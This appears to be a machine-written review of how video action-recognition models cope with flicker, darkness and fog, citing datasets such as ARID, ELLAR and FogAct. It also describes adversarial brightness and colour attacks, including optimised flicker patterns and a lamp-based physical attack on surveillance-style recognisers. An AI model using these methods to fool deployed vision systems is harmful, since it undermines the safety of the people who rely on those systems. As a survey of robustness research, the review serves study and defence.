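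One detector did not find at least one object the system was already tracking in 61% of its runs, and the other two did not in 56% of theirs. Some of these objects may have left the frame or passed behind something, so not every case was necessarily an error. The system fills such gaps for up to two frames by predicting where the object should be. In one comparison, this raised average precision from 0.577 to 0.617, which suggests many of the missing objects were still there.

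Models that label every pixel are also unstable. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that, in drone footage, between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the model. For one model, the drone's movement seems to explain only a small part of this. When the researchers used depth measurements and the camera's position to match points between frames, the average share of changed labels across five scenes fell from 30.25% to 26.24%.

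Camera movement therefore explained a small part of the instability. Changes in light or viewing angle, and matching errors, could all contribute to the rest. Neither study isolated the effect of lighting.

### Do these results apply to models that read whole clips?

The results for image models and detectors do not directly apply to video models, which might be more or less stable. Combining frames can hide a brief error. Suppose a model scores eight frames separately and averages the results. If the margin is 0.8 in seven frames and −0.4 in the eighth, the average is 0.65 and the label stays correct. A detector that must answer for every frame would fail on the eighth. Averaging does not help if a slow change in exposure lowers the margin in most frames.

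Models that compare frames may also mistake flicker for movement, and sparse sampling does not necessarily prevent this. At 30 frames per second under 50 Hz mains, the flicker bands take three positions in turn. A model that takes every second frame, like SlowFast, still receives all three positions, as does one that takes every 32nd, like TimeSformer. But many training videos contain automatic exposure changes and mains flicker, so models may have learned to ignore them.

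Training on video seems to make image models more stable. *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) tested VITO, an image model that first learned from unlabelled video, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. VITO beat a standard ImageNet model by 3% on the anchor frames and by 5% on the worst neighbouring frames. The larger gain on neighbouring frames suggests VITO learned to tolerate some ordinary changes over time. But VITO still labels single frames, and the test does not separate the effects of lighting from those of movement.

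The synthetic tests on Mini Kinetics-C use whole clips, but each severity level applies one fixed brightness or contrast setting to the entire video, so the tests don't measure the effect of changes between frames. To measure that effect, researchers could film the same actions with locked and automatic exposure, under steady and flickering lamps, and compare the labels that video models give to each version.

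## How well are actions recognised in dark or foggy footage?

Models can recognise actions well in moderately dark footage if they have trained on similar footage. On ARID, the first dataset of actions filmed in the dark, the best networks now label about 97% of clips correctly. On the much darker ELLAR dataset, a 2026 network reaches 55% accuracy. Fog lowered one standard model's accuracy by 27 percentage points when the model had trained only on clear videos, and by 12 points when it had trained on foggy ones.

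### What darkness does besides lowering brightness

A negative brightness offset or a gamma curve leaves out several effects of having too little light. One is shot noise, the grain caused by the random arrival of light. If a pixel collects N photons (particles of light) on average, the typical variation is √N, so

signal ÷ noise = N ÷ √N = √N

When a pixel collects about 10,000 photons, the count varies randomly by about 100, or 1%. With a hundredth of the light, it collects about 100 photons and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. Brightening the frame afterwards multiplies the picture and this noise equally, so the noise stays at 10%. The sensor's electronics add further noise.

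Rounding also distorts colour. Suppose the light falls to 1/200 of its original level. Ignoring the camera's tone curve, a bluish pixel with red, green and blue values of 60, 120 and 180 becomes 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which the camera stores as 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 200 to restore the brightness then gives 0, 200 and 200, which is turquoise.

A camera can collect more light by keeping the shutter open longer, but moving objects then blur. A hand moving at 600 pixels per second travels 1.2 pixels during a 1/500-second exposure and 20 pixels during a 1/30-second exposure, the longest possible at 30 frames per second. *Event-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, simulates low light by combining darkening, sensor noise and motion blur.

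Real dark footage also tends to have lower contrast than artificially darkened footage. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Arid*, compared their night recordings with darkened clips from HMDB51, a collection of about 7,000 videos in 51 classes. They darkened the clips with a gamma curve, typically raising each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the fifth power. On the 0-to-255 scale, this turns a mid-grey of 128 into 8 but leaves a white window at 255. The average pixel value was below 10% of the maximum in both sets, but the standard deviation was about 0.10 in the real footage and 0.18 in the synthetic footage. After both sets were brightened with the same gamma curve, the standard deviations were about 0.11 and 0.36, so the real frames looked pale. The two sets show different scenes, which may explain part of the gap.

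### The haze equation

Fog adds light to a picture as well as removing it. Droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter light from the surroundings towards it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Fog*, simulate fog with the standard haze equation:

I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x))

t(x) = e^(−β·d(x))

Here J(x) is the clear value of pixel x, I(x) is its foggy value, and A is the brightness of the light that the fog scatters. The transmission, t, is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d increases, and β measures the density of the fog.

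If everything in the frame is equally far away, t is the same for every pixel. The equation then describes a contrast change around the frame's mean, μ, followed by a brightness offset:

c = t

b = (1 − t)(A − μ)

With a transmission of 0.5 and scattered light of 220, the haze equation changes the grey frame's values from 60, 120 and 180 to 140, 170 and 200. Applying a contrast factor of 0.5 to the original values gives 90, 120 and 150, and adding an offset of 50 then produces the same result.

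Real scenes have depth, so a single contrast factor can't describe fog across the whole frame. With β = 0.05 per metre, a person 10 metres away keeps 61% of their contrast and a building 40 metres away keeps 14%. Instance normalisation, which uses one mean and one spread for the whole frame, could cancel the fog's effect at one of these distances but not both. The equation also assumes uniform fog and leaves out blur.

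### Dark footage: ARID, ELLAR and other datasets

Xu and colleagues recorded the ARID dataset at night with three commercial cameras. Its 3,784 clips show 11 volunteers performing 11 actions, such as drinking, running and sitting, in nine indoor and nine outdoor places. Almost none of the clips have a light pointed directly at the actor. The researchers trained networks on about 70% of the groups of clips and tested them on the rest. I3D labelled 68.3% of test clips correctly and the best network, 3D-ResNeXt-101, labelled 74.7%, compared with about 9% for guessing. Adding optical flow to I3D raised its accuracy to 72.8%, so movement remained useful in the dark.

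Xu and colleagues mapped which parts of a frame most influenced the network 3D-ResNeXt-101. It relied mainly on the actor in normally lit clips, but often on the surroundings in dark ones. In one clip, it recognised jumping from a strip of background that the actor uncovered by jumping backwards. A network that depends on background cues might fail in an unfamiliar place.

Later networks correctly classify almost all clips in the original ARID, but they are less accurate on ARID 1.5, an enlarged version with 5,572 clips. *MD-BERT* (Suresh Dass, Barua and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.9% accuracy on the original and 87.4% on ARID 1.5.

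Ha, Bae and colleagues (2024) argue in *ELLAR* that simple brightening is enough to make earlier dark datasets visible. They filmed more than 12,000 clips of 12 actions in much darker conditions. Five actors performed in three outdoor and two indoor places, in front of two webcams and a camera made for robots. They found that about 96% of pixels were zero in the outdoor part and 99.98% in the indoor part, which would leave about ten non-zero pixels in a 224 by 224 indoor frame.

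On all of ELLAR, Ha and colleagues measured accuracies of 15.5% for TimeSformer and 35.0% for Video Swin. Their own method, DGAM, reached 38.4%. It selects one of several gamma corrections based on the clip's brightness, then labels the clip using a classification head matched to that correction. Illumi-Net, a 2026 network, reaches 55.13% on ELLAR and 75.95% on LUMINA-26, a low-light dataset from June 2026.

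Other datasets cover more actions or add a second sensor. *OwlSight* (2025) introduced Dark-101, which contains 18,310 dark videos in 101 classes, selected from existing datasets and the internet using the average darkness of ARID 1.5 as the threshold. *DarkAct* (2026) pairs colour with thermal video in 12,778 recordings of 27 actions. Thermal cameras record heat, so they do not need visible light, but Xu and colleagues point out that installing them widely would be expensive.

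Lighting is one of 15 categories in UCF101-DS, the naturally shifted test set by Schiappa and colleagues. The set has 4,708 clips in 47 classes, an average of 314 per category. Like most natural footage, the clips have no normally lit copies for comparison.

### Does brightening the frames first help?

Brightening makes dark footage easier for people to watch, but its effect on recognition depends on the method and the network. Xu and colleagues applied five brightening methods to ARID. Gamma correction and histogram equalisation use simple formulas. LIME and BIMEF estimate how light falls on the scene, and KinD is a neural network trained to improve dark pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

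| Brightening method | C3D | I3D | 3D-ResNet-101 | 3D-ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| Gamma correction | 44.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 78.1 |
| Histogram equalisation | 39.5 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 75.8 |
| LIME | 39.6 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| BIMEF | 45.2 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| KinD | 46.6 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 69.6 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 20 combinations of enhancement method and network and fell in nine. With roughly 1,100 test clips per split, changes of a point or two could be due to chance, but some were much larger. KinD raised C3D's accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered 3D-ResNeXt-101's by 5.1. Only gamma correction helped all four networks, although its output was still low in contrast and did not look the best. Xu and colleagues suggest that some methods add noise and alter the distribution of pixel values in ways that cause recognition errors.

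Tests on synthetically darkened video overstate how much brightening helps with real dark footage. Gamma correction raised I3D's accuracy from 27.9% to 41.8% on the darkened HMDB51 clips, but added only 0.9 points on ARID, which contains real dark footage. The synthetic clips have no added sensor noise, and they were darkened with a gamma curve that gamma correction can partly reverse.

Brightening might matter more for a model that has never trained on dark footage. *Self-Aligned Concave Curve* (2022) tested this by training I3D on about 2,600 normally lit clips and evaluating it on about 800 from ARID. Two methods designed to brighten video helped only a little, and the accuracies in the comparison ranged from 47.1% to 52.1%. The choice of method mattered far more for detecting faces in dark pictures, where average precision across three detectors was 15.5% without brightening, 37.1% with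 the best method listed and 12.7% with the worst.

Brightening footage, like applying a normalisation layer, can't recover lost detail, but it can make the remaining detail more like a network's training data. *Going Deeper into Recognizing Actions in Dark Environments* (2022), a study of a public competition on an extended version of the ARID dataset, also concludes that current networks do not always work well on dark footage, even when combined with visual enhancement.

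### How MD-BERT combines raw and brightened frames

MD-BERT uses both raw and brightened frames. It takes 64 frames and makes three versions of each: one unchanged, one with a gamma correction that raises a pixel value of 20 to about 92, and one with histogram equalisation.

A 3D convolutional network processes each of the three versions separately and produces 512 features for each of eight time steps. A fusion module adds the three sets of features and calculates a weight for each version from the sum. It then divides the weights by their total, so that 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, become 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. Finally, it multiplies each version's features by that version's weight and adds the results.

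The last stage is based on BERT, a language model. It marks each time step with its position and uses attention to combine information from earlier and later steps. A classifier then turns the combined result into a label.

Suresh Dass and colleagues tested MD-BERT with different pairs of inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Versions of the frames | ARID 1.0 | ARID 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
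| Raw and gamma-corrected | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| Raw and equalised | 95.2 | 85.0 |
| Gamma-corrected and equalised | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| All three | 96.9 | 87.4 |

Removing the raw frames lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points on each dataset, while removing either brightened version lowered it by 1.7 to 2.5 points. This suggests that brightening helps, but the researchers did not test raw frames alone, so it is unclear how much accuracy would fall without any brightening.

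The other parts also made small contributions. Removing the fusion module lowered the score on ARID 1.0 by 1.8 points, and removing the BERT stage lowered it by 1.1. The underlying network may matter more. DarkLight, an earlier method that combines raw and gamma-corrected frames, scored 87.3% with one 3D network and 94.0% with the network that MD-BERT also uses. MD-BERT's lead of 0.3 points over the next best method is about three clips in a test split of 1,100.

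### What does fog cost?

FogAct allows a more direct comparison than the dark datasets because it contains a clear and a foggy recording of every performance. Liu and colleagues placed two identically set cameras side by side, with a fog machine in front of the right one. They recorded 4,862 pairs of videos, covering 55 actions in 10 indoor and outdoor scenes. The fog was either light or dense, and the cameras filmed each action from the front, back, left and right.

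The supplement to *Seeing Through Fog* reports results for ActionCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to video, after training on different parts of the dataset. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. One column is for a model first trained on CLIP's pictures paired with text, and the other is for a model first trained on Kinetics-400.

| Training videos | Test videos | Pictures with text | Kinetics-400 |
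|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 86.7 | 79.5 |
| Clear | Foggy | 59.8 | 51.7 |
| Foggy | Foggy | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Clear and foggy | Foggy | 79.7 | 78.5 |
| Defogged | Defogged | 75.7 | 64.4 |

Fog lowered accuracy by 26.9 points for the model pretrained on images and text, when it was then trained on clear videos. Synthetic fog on Mini Kinetics-C caused similar losses, although the models and actions differ. Training the first model on foggy videos instead recovered 15.2 points, more than half the loss, so unfamiliarity with fog caused much of it. Training on both clear and foggy videos recovered more, but it doubled the number of training videos.

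These figures measure the effect of machine-made fog, not natural fog. If most of the fog stayed near the lens, light from near and distant objects passed through almost the same amount of it, so contrast would fall less with distance than the haze equation predicts for a foggy street. The videos were also split randomly into training and test sets, so the same volunteers may appear in both, which would make the test easier.

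Measurements in the supplement also suggest that the fog did more than lower contrast. The average contrast score fell by about half, from 59.4 to 30.5, while the edge score, which measures the variance of sharp local changes, fell from 371.1 to 13.6. If the fog had only multiplied each pixel's distance from the mean by 0.51, the edge score would have been multiplied by the square of that factor, falling to about 98. The much larger drop suggests that blur, or video compression acting on faint detail, also removed fine structure.

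### How FogNet learns from paired videos

FogNet trains on pairs of clear and foggy recordings, using the clear one as a guide, but needs only the foggy video afterwards. It samples eight frames from each recording and extracts their features with CLIP's image encoder.

First, a selection module applies attention to the clear and foggy features together, which favours features that the two recordings share. An enhancement module then uses the features of each recording to add information to those of the other. A training penalty trains the model to match each foggy frame more closely to the clear frame from the same moment than to any other frame. FogNet then chooses the closest written description, as CLIP does. In normal use there is no clear recording, so FogNet uses the foggy features in place of the clear ones.

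FogNet reached 88.7% on foggy videos, 13.7 points more than ActionCLIP trained on foggy videos alone. Adding only the selection module to ActionCLIP gave 86.9%, only the enhancement module 79.4%, and only the frame-matching penalty 84.1%. The gains overlap, since selection and enhancement together reached 88.1%. Adding the penalty to these two modules gave the remaining 0.6 points, which could be due to chance with about 995 test videos. FogNet trains on both clear and foggy videos, so ActionCLIP trained on both is a fairer baseline. FogNet leads it by 9.0 points.

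Removing the fog first was less effective and, as with brightening, did not reliably improve accuracy. OST, the best existing recogniser in the comparison, scored 83.2% on the foggy videos. With three defogging methods, it scored 58.0%, 83.3% and 85.2%, and further training the best of these methods on FogAct raised the score only to 85.4%. For the ActionCLIP model that started from Kinetics-400, defogging lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 64.4%, even though the training and test videos were defogged the same way.

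FogNet was also more accurate when trained on recorded fog than on simulated fog. When the researchers replaced the foggy training videos with simulations, its accuracy on FogAct fell from 88.7% to 71.5%. They also tested models on foggy videos from public websites, where FogNet scored 70%, OST 60% and ActionCLIP 50%. All three scores are multiples of ten, so this test may have contained very few videos.

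### Would a person make the same mistakes?

Nobody appears to have measured how well people recognise the actions in ARID, ELLAR or FogAct. Liu and colleagues recruited 21 people, but only to rate the quality of real and simulated foggy pictures. Xu and colleagues report that many raw ARID clips are difficult for the naked eye, but they did not measure how often viewers fail.

The darkest part of ELLAR is the footage most likely to have lost the information needed to recognise actions. Outdoors, Ha and colleagues report 57.5% accuracy for actors in bright clothes and 35.0% for actors in dark ones. Indoors, the figures were 13.5% and 16.0%, not far above the 8.3% expected from guessing. Bright clothing no longer helped, as one would expect if almost every pixel were black.

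Yet some of these indoor clips must contain usable evidence. Ha and colleagues trained Video Swin only on the indoor clips and tested it on the outdoor ones. It correctly labelled 55.4% of the clips from one webcam, 31.1% from the robotics camera and 10.3% from the other webcam. It could hardly have reached 55.4% if its training clips contained nothing related to the actions. The amount of usable evidence therefore seems to depend on the camera as well as the light. Illumi-Net also scored nearly 17 points higher than DGAM on ELLAR, which suggests that many of DGAM's errors came from the model and not from missing evidence.

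ARID shows why a human test should include brightened clips. When a clip's pixel values run only from 0 to 20, a person may see a black screen, but a network can use the differences between those values. Accuracy of 97% means that nearly all the test clips contain enough evidence for a network to recognise the action, although some of that evidence may come from the background. If viewers could name an action only after the clip was brightened, they would have failed on the raw clip because of the limits of the display and human sight, not because information was missing.

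The foggy videos in FogAct also keep most of the information needed to recognise actions, since FogNet labels nearly nine in ten of them correctly. Some of its errors involve small movements that fog could easily hide. It labelled 28% of nods as head shakes and 25% of head shakes as standing. People might confuse these actions too, and comparing their answers on the clear and foggy recordings in each pair would show how often the fog is responsible.

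## Can a brightness change be chosen to mislead a video model?

A brightness change can be chosen to mislead a video model, at least when it varies from frame to frame and can also tint the picture. Researchers shifted the colour of each whole frame by its own small amount, averaging about 1% of the pixel range, and made the video model I3D mislabel every video they tried. A much stronger flicker pattern, the same for all videos, made I3D mislabel 93% of the videos it had labelled correctly without it. The researchers searched for these patterns with full knowledge of the model, so the results measure its worst-case sensitivity, not how often ordinary lighting causes errors.

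### One colour offset per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added one offset to all the red values in each frame, another to all the green values and a third to all the blue values. The offsets differ between frames but not between positions in a frame, so they add no edges or texture. Three equal offsets change only the brightness, while unequal ones also change the colour. The researchers did not test a pattern that changes brightness alone.

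Their version of I3D takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 13.5 million numbers. The attack controls only 90 × 3 = 270 offsets. Because the researchers had access to the model's weights, they could calculate how a small change in each offset would alter the class probabilities and adjust all 270 together, step by step.

The two-class model gives a rough estimate of how much such a search can add. Suppose each of the 270 offsets can raise or lower the margin by 0.01. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total change is typically √270 × 0.01, or about 0.16. If every offset lowers the margin, the total is 270 × 0.01 = 2.7, about 16 times as much. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a deep network doesn't simply add up the effects of the offsets, and one pattern can't work equally well on every video.

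### The objective and its two penalties

The search has two aims, to change the label and to keep the flicker hard to notice. It minimises

λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + average classification loss

D₁ is a penalty on size, D₂ is a penalty on change over time, and λ, β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each part.

The classification loss depends on the margin, g, measured here in probabilities. It reaches zero only when a wrong class leads by a chosen amount, a:

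- if g is 0 or more, loss = g + a
- if g is between −a and 0, loss = (g + a)² ÷ a
- if g is −a or less, loss = 0

With a = 0.05, a margin of 0.30 gives a loss of 0.35, a margin of −0.02 gives 0.018, and a margin of −0.05 gives zero. Once this loss reaches zero, only the penalties matter, so the search makes the pattern smaller and smoother while keeping the wrong label. In one example, the label changed after 40 steps. The pattern then shrank, and by step 600 the wrong class led by 0.05.

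If δₜ is the offset of frame t in one colour channel, the penalties are

D₁ = average of δₜ²

D₂ = average of (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + average of (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

The first part of D₂ penalises differences between neighbouring frames, which people see as flicker. The second part penalises sudden reversals and spikes. The table shows both penalties for three repeating patterns of equal size.

| Repeating offsets | Size penalty, D₁ | Change penalty, D₂ |
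|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 10, 10, −10, −10 | 100 | 600 |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 | 100 | 2,000 |

Reducing one penalty can increase the other. For a clip of someone juggling, Pony and colleagues ran the search once with only the size penalty and once with only the change penalty. With the size penalty, the offsets averaged 2.97% of the pixel range and changed by 4.84% between frames. With the change penalty, they averaged 7.45% and changed by 2.20%. The researchers judged the smoother pattern less noticeable, even though its offsets were two and a half times as large. They did not test this with viewers.

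### How often did the patterns work?

Pony and colleagues used only Kinetics-400 videos that the model had labelled correctly, so the fooling ratio here equals the attack success rate. The last two columns of the table are percentages of the pixel range.

| What the pattern had to fit | Model | Fooling ratio (%) | Average offset | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
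| One video | R(2+1)D | 93.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| One class | I3D | 90.2 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| All videos | I3D | 93.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| All videos, without synchronisation | I3D | 83.1 | 18.0 | 14.0 |

The researchers made a separate pattern for each of hundreds of clips in the single-video tests. In the single-class tests, they made one pattern for each of 100 classes and tested it on new videos from that class. They used the Kinetics-400 validation set to develop one pattern for all videos, then tested it on 5,000 other videos.

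The 100% and 93.0% results for I3D come from patterns of very different strength. On a scale from 0 to 255, the pattern made for one video shifts pixel values by an average of 2.6, and the pattern made for all videos shifts them by about 40. So these results do not show that one barely visible flicker can fool I3D on almost any video.

The pattern for all videos normally has to start on the clip's first frame, which an attacker outside a laboratory would rarely be able to identify. Pony and colleagues removed this requirement by randomly shifting the pattern's starting point during both the search and the test. The fooling ratio fell by about 10 percentage points, to 83.1%, even though the pattern's average offset was larger.

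### Optimised flicker compared with random flicker

Any strong flicker might confuse a video model, even if the flicker is random. Pony and colleagues therefore compared the single pattern they had optimised for all videos with three kinds of random flicker. The first column of the table gives the largest offset allowed, as a share of the pixel range. The other columns give I3D's fooling ratio in per cent.

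| Limit | Random values | Random extremes | Optimised values, shuffled | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (13 levels) | 8.4 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 26.2 |
| 10% (26 levels) | 14.2 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 58.4 |
| 15% (38 levels) | 20.3 | 34.2 | 29.3 | 78.1 |
| 20% (51 levels) | 32.1 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 93.0 |

"Random values" come from anywhere between the optimised pattern's lowest and highest offsets, and "random extremes" use only those two. The shuffled pattern is the most informative comparison because it contains the same offsets as the optimised one, in a random order across frames and colours. At the 20% limit, shuffling reduced the fooling ratio from 93.0% to 42.0%, so more than half of the pattern's success depends on how the offsets are arranged.

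Even so, optimisation explains only part of the 93.0%, since random flicker of the same strength fools I3D on 32% to 48% of videos. At the 5% limit, optimisation adds 14 to 18 percentage points, and nearly three-quarters of the videos keep their correct label.

Constant brightening seems to do less harm than flicker. When Yi and colleagues brightened videos by 10% to 50% of the range, their I3D's accuracy fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points, about a tenth of its accuracy on clean videos. Random flicker of at most 10% caused the other I3D to misclassify 14% to 24% of the videos it had labelled correctly. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a fall in accuracy is a net figure and the flicker also changed the colours. But a larger effect from flicker is plausible, since filters that compare frames can respond to flicker as they would to movement.

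A pattern optimised on one model can also fool another. At the 20% limit, a pattern developed on R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 90.3% for R3D's own pattern and at most 57.6% for random flicker. At 5%, a pattern developed on MC3 fooled R(2+1)D on only 12.3%, not much more than the 9.4% for shuffled offsets. All three models are 18-layer 3D networks trained on the same videos, so a pattern might transfer less well to a transformer.

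### Flickering light in a room

Pony and colleagues also produced the flicker with a coloured lamp while someone performed actions in front of a camera. In one example, I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" during the flicker and returned to "ironing" afterwards. Both changes were delayed because each decision used the last 90 frames.

The researchers had fitted this pattern to an earlier recording of a similar scene. A pattern that works for any scene and action has to be stronger, and they acknowledge that people can see it. They suggest that a viewer might notice the flicker without suspecting an attack.

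They give examples of the lamp working but no success rate. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, nevertheless gives the lamp a fooling ratio of 93% on I3D, R3D and MC3. In the original study, the results when a computer adds the pattern to the video file are 93% for I3D, 90.3% for R3D and 77.1% for MC3. The survey found no other recent physical attack on action recognition.

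### MultAV: multiplying pixel values

Most attacks add a small positive or negative number to each pixel value. Lo and Patel (2021), in *MultAV*, multiplied the values instead, an idea they took from the speckle noise in radar and ultrasound pictures. At each step, their attack multiplies or divides every value by a number slightly above 1, whichever increases the model's error. A limit, r, restricts the total change:

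1/r ≤ x′ ÷ x ≤ r

With r = 1.04, a pixel value of 200 can change to anything between 192.3 and 208, while a value of 20 can change only to between 19.2 and 20.8. Black pixels do not change at all. Because the possible change depends on each pixel's value, the outlines of objects appear in the perturbation. Multiplying all pixels by the same factor would resemble a change of exposure, but MultAV is not simply a brightness change because it gives each pixel its own factor.

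Lo and Patel used MultAV to test adversarial training, which attacks a model throughout its training and teaches it to label the attacked videos correctly. They trained one copy of a 3D ResNet-18 against additive attacks and another against multiplicative attacks of similar strength, then attacked both with MultAV. The table gives percentage accuracy on UCF101, where the network scored 76.9% with ordinary training and no attack.

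| Where MultAV changes the video | Ordinary training | Additive adversarial training | Multiplicative adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, with a limit on each | 7.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Every pixel, with a limit on the total | 2.7 | 9.9 | 16.2 |
| A border around the frame | 0.3 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| A rectangle | 2.3 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 100 scattered pixels per frame | 4.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 |

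Additive training protected the network less in every case. Lo and Patel attribute this to how multiplicative changes depend on the picture's content. The limits on the size of the changes may also contribute. For the attack in the first row, additive training allowed changes of up to 4 levels, but with r = 1.04 any value above 100 can change by more than that. The attack could therefore change bright areas by more than the training had covered.

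Additive training still provided most of the protection against that attack, raising accuracy from 7.2% to 41.6%. Lo and Patel also did not test additive attacks on the network they trained against multiplicative ones. Each type of training may work best against its own type of attack.

### Lightness and colour changes on still images

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, optimised a curve of 64 straight segments that gives each lightness value in a photograph a new value without changing the colours. In the basic version, the curve can only rise, so lighter pixels stay lighter than darker ones, as they do after a gamma change. This version misled a ResNet50 image classifier 84.3% of the time.

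The final version succeeded 97.5% of the time, partly because its curve can also fall, which makes some light areas darker than areas that were originally dimmer. Ordinary brightness and contrast controls cannot do this, so 84.3% better indicates what a plain lightness adjustment can achieve. Pictures from the basic version misled three other networks only 12% to 24% of the time. In a small physical test, Huang and colleagues lit 50 objects to imitate the attacked pictures. This succeeded 80% of the time, but the new lighting also changed the shadows.

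*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) keeps a picture's lightness and changes its colours. It applies random colour shifts to different regions until the model's label changes, so it needs only the model's output. It leaves the colours of people unchanged and keeps sky, water and plants within natural colour ranges. The altered pictures misled ResNet50 on 91.7% of ImageNet pictures, and the same altered pictures misled AlexNet, an older network, 59.2% of the time.

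Adversarial training against small additive changes gave almost no protection from ColorFool. On a CIFAR-10 network that combined such training with another defence, ColorFool succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a standard additive attack.

### Has anyone optimised a single contrast factor for a whole video?

No published study appears to have searched for the contrast factor that most harms an action recognition model when applied equally to every frame. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised changes that only had to resemble brightness, contrast or gamma shifts, and they tested models that control robots.

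Such attacks exist for still images. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, optimised one brightness offset and one contrast factor for each picture, along with one setting each for hue, saturation and rotation. Their contrast factor multiplies the pixel values directly, so it also makes the picture darker or brighter. An ordinary ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet was 33.4% when the attack combined hue, saturation and rotation. Adding brightness reduced it to 25.8%, and adding contrast as well reduced it to 21.1%. These figures do not measure the effect of brightness or contrast alone.

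A ResNet50 adversarially trained against small additive changes did worse than the ordinary network under the combined attack, with 9.0% accuracy. Its lower clean accuracy, 62.4% compared with 76.1%, explains only part of the gap, because it kept 14% of its clean accuracy under attack while the ordinary network kept 28%.

Running the model on a video at 101 contrast factors, from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.01, would be enough to find the worst one. The worst-case accuracy is the share of videos that the model labels correctly at all of these factors. In the two-class model, the margin m + c·s changes linearly with the contrast factor, so the most harmful factor is always the smallest or largest allowed. A deep network's margin might be lowest somewhere in between, so the whole range needs testing.

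The predictions behind Mini Kinetics-C could provide a rough answer without new attacks. Yi and colleagues tested each video at five contrast factors but published only the average accuracy, which was 46.3% for I3D. The share of videos that I3D labelled correctly at all five factors cannot exceed its accuracy at the worst one, so it is at most 46.3% and probably much lower.

Randomly chosen changes can also greatly reduce accuracy when only one number varies. *TSS* (2020) reports that an attacker who randomly changed brightness by up to 40% in either direction reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. A drop this large probably means the attacker could try several changes on each picture.

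Verification covers every value in a range, including those between the tested settings. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* applied it to 1,145 pictures that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and found that the classifier was about as robust to brightness changes as to contrast changes. The guarantee for the hammer-throw video clip described earlier covers brightness but not contrast.

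### How do recent models fare in VCR-Bench?

None of the 14 attacks in VCR-Bench, a 2026 test suite by Plinskiy and colleagues, is purely photometric. Most change pixels individually. StAdv moves parts of the picture slightly, and StyleFool imitates the style of another picture, which alters texture as well as colour. The suite contains neither the flickering attack nor MultAV, so its results are evidence of how well recent models withstand attacks in general, rather than brightness attacks in particular.

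The researchers report results for 19 models on 100 videos from Kinetics-400. The table shows seven of them, with percentages averaged over the attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1 | 66.0 | 28.6 |
| TSM | 63.1 | 54.9 | 28.5 |
| Video Swin | 74.8 | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 27.0 |
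| TimeSformer | 75.2 | 66.1 | 25.5 |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0 | 76.9 | 10.8 |

High clean accuracy did not make a model hard to attack. UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy of all 19 models, but under attack it did slightly worse than TSM, an older network whose clean accuracy was nearly 24 points lower. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a model combines evidence over time matters more than whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network.

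TAdaFormer, which adapts its calculations over time, was the most robust, and the attacks on it also distorted the videos more visibly. But its attack success rate is based on about 80 correctly labelled videos, so it could be off by roughly 11 points in either direction, and the fact that it is lower than TSM's could be due to chance. The suite supports InternVideo2, but the published results don't include it, and V-JEPA is not in the suite.

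The averages also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Across the models, I-FGSM, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts pixels to increase the model's error, succeeded 93.0% of the time and left accuracy at 5.2%. StAdv succeeded 9.6% of the time and left accuracy at 67.0%.

Some simple treatments of the input weakened I-FGSM slightly. Cropping and resizing the frames raised accuracy under attack from 5.2% to 9.2%, and rotating them raised it to 14.0%. Both move the picture, so a perturbation fitted to exact pixel positions no longer lines up with the model's filters. These treatments would probably do little against the flickering attack, because its offsets are the same at every position in a frame.

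## Do models that answer questions about video cope better with bad exposure?

The available tests do not show that models that answer questions about video cope better with bad exposure than action recognition models do. In GRAPE-Bench, 23 video question-answering models lost an average of 5.7 percentage points on overexposed video and 9.6 on underexposed video. These models may tolerate low contrast better, but the evidence for that comes from still images.

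### From frames to a written answer

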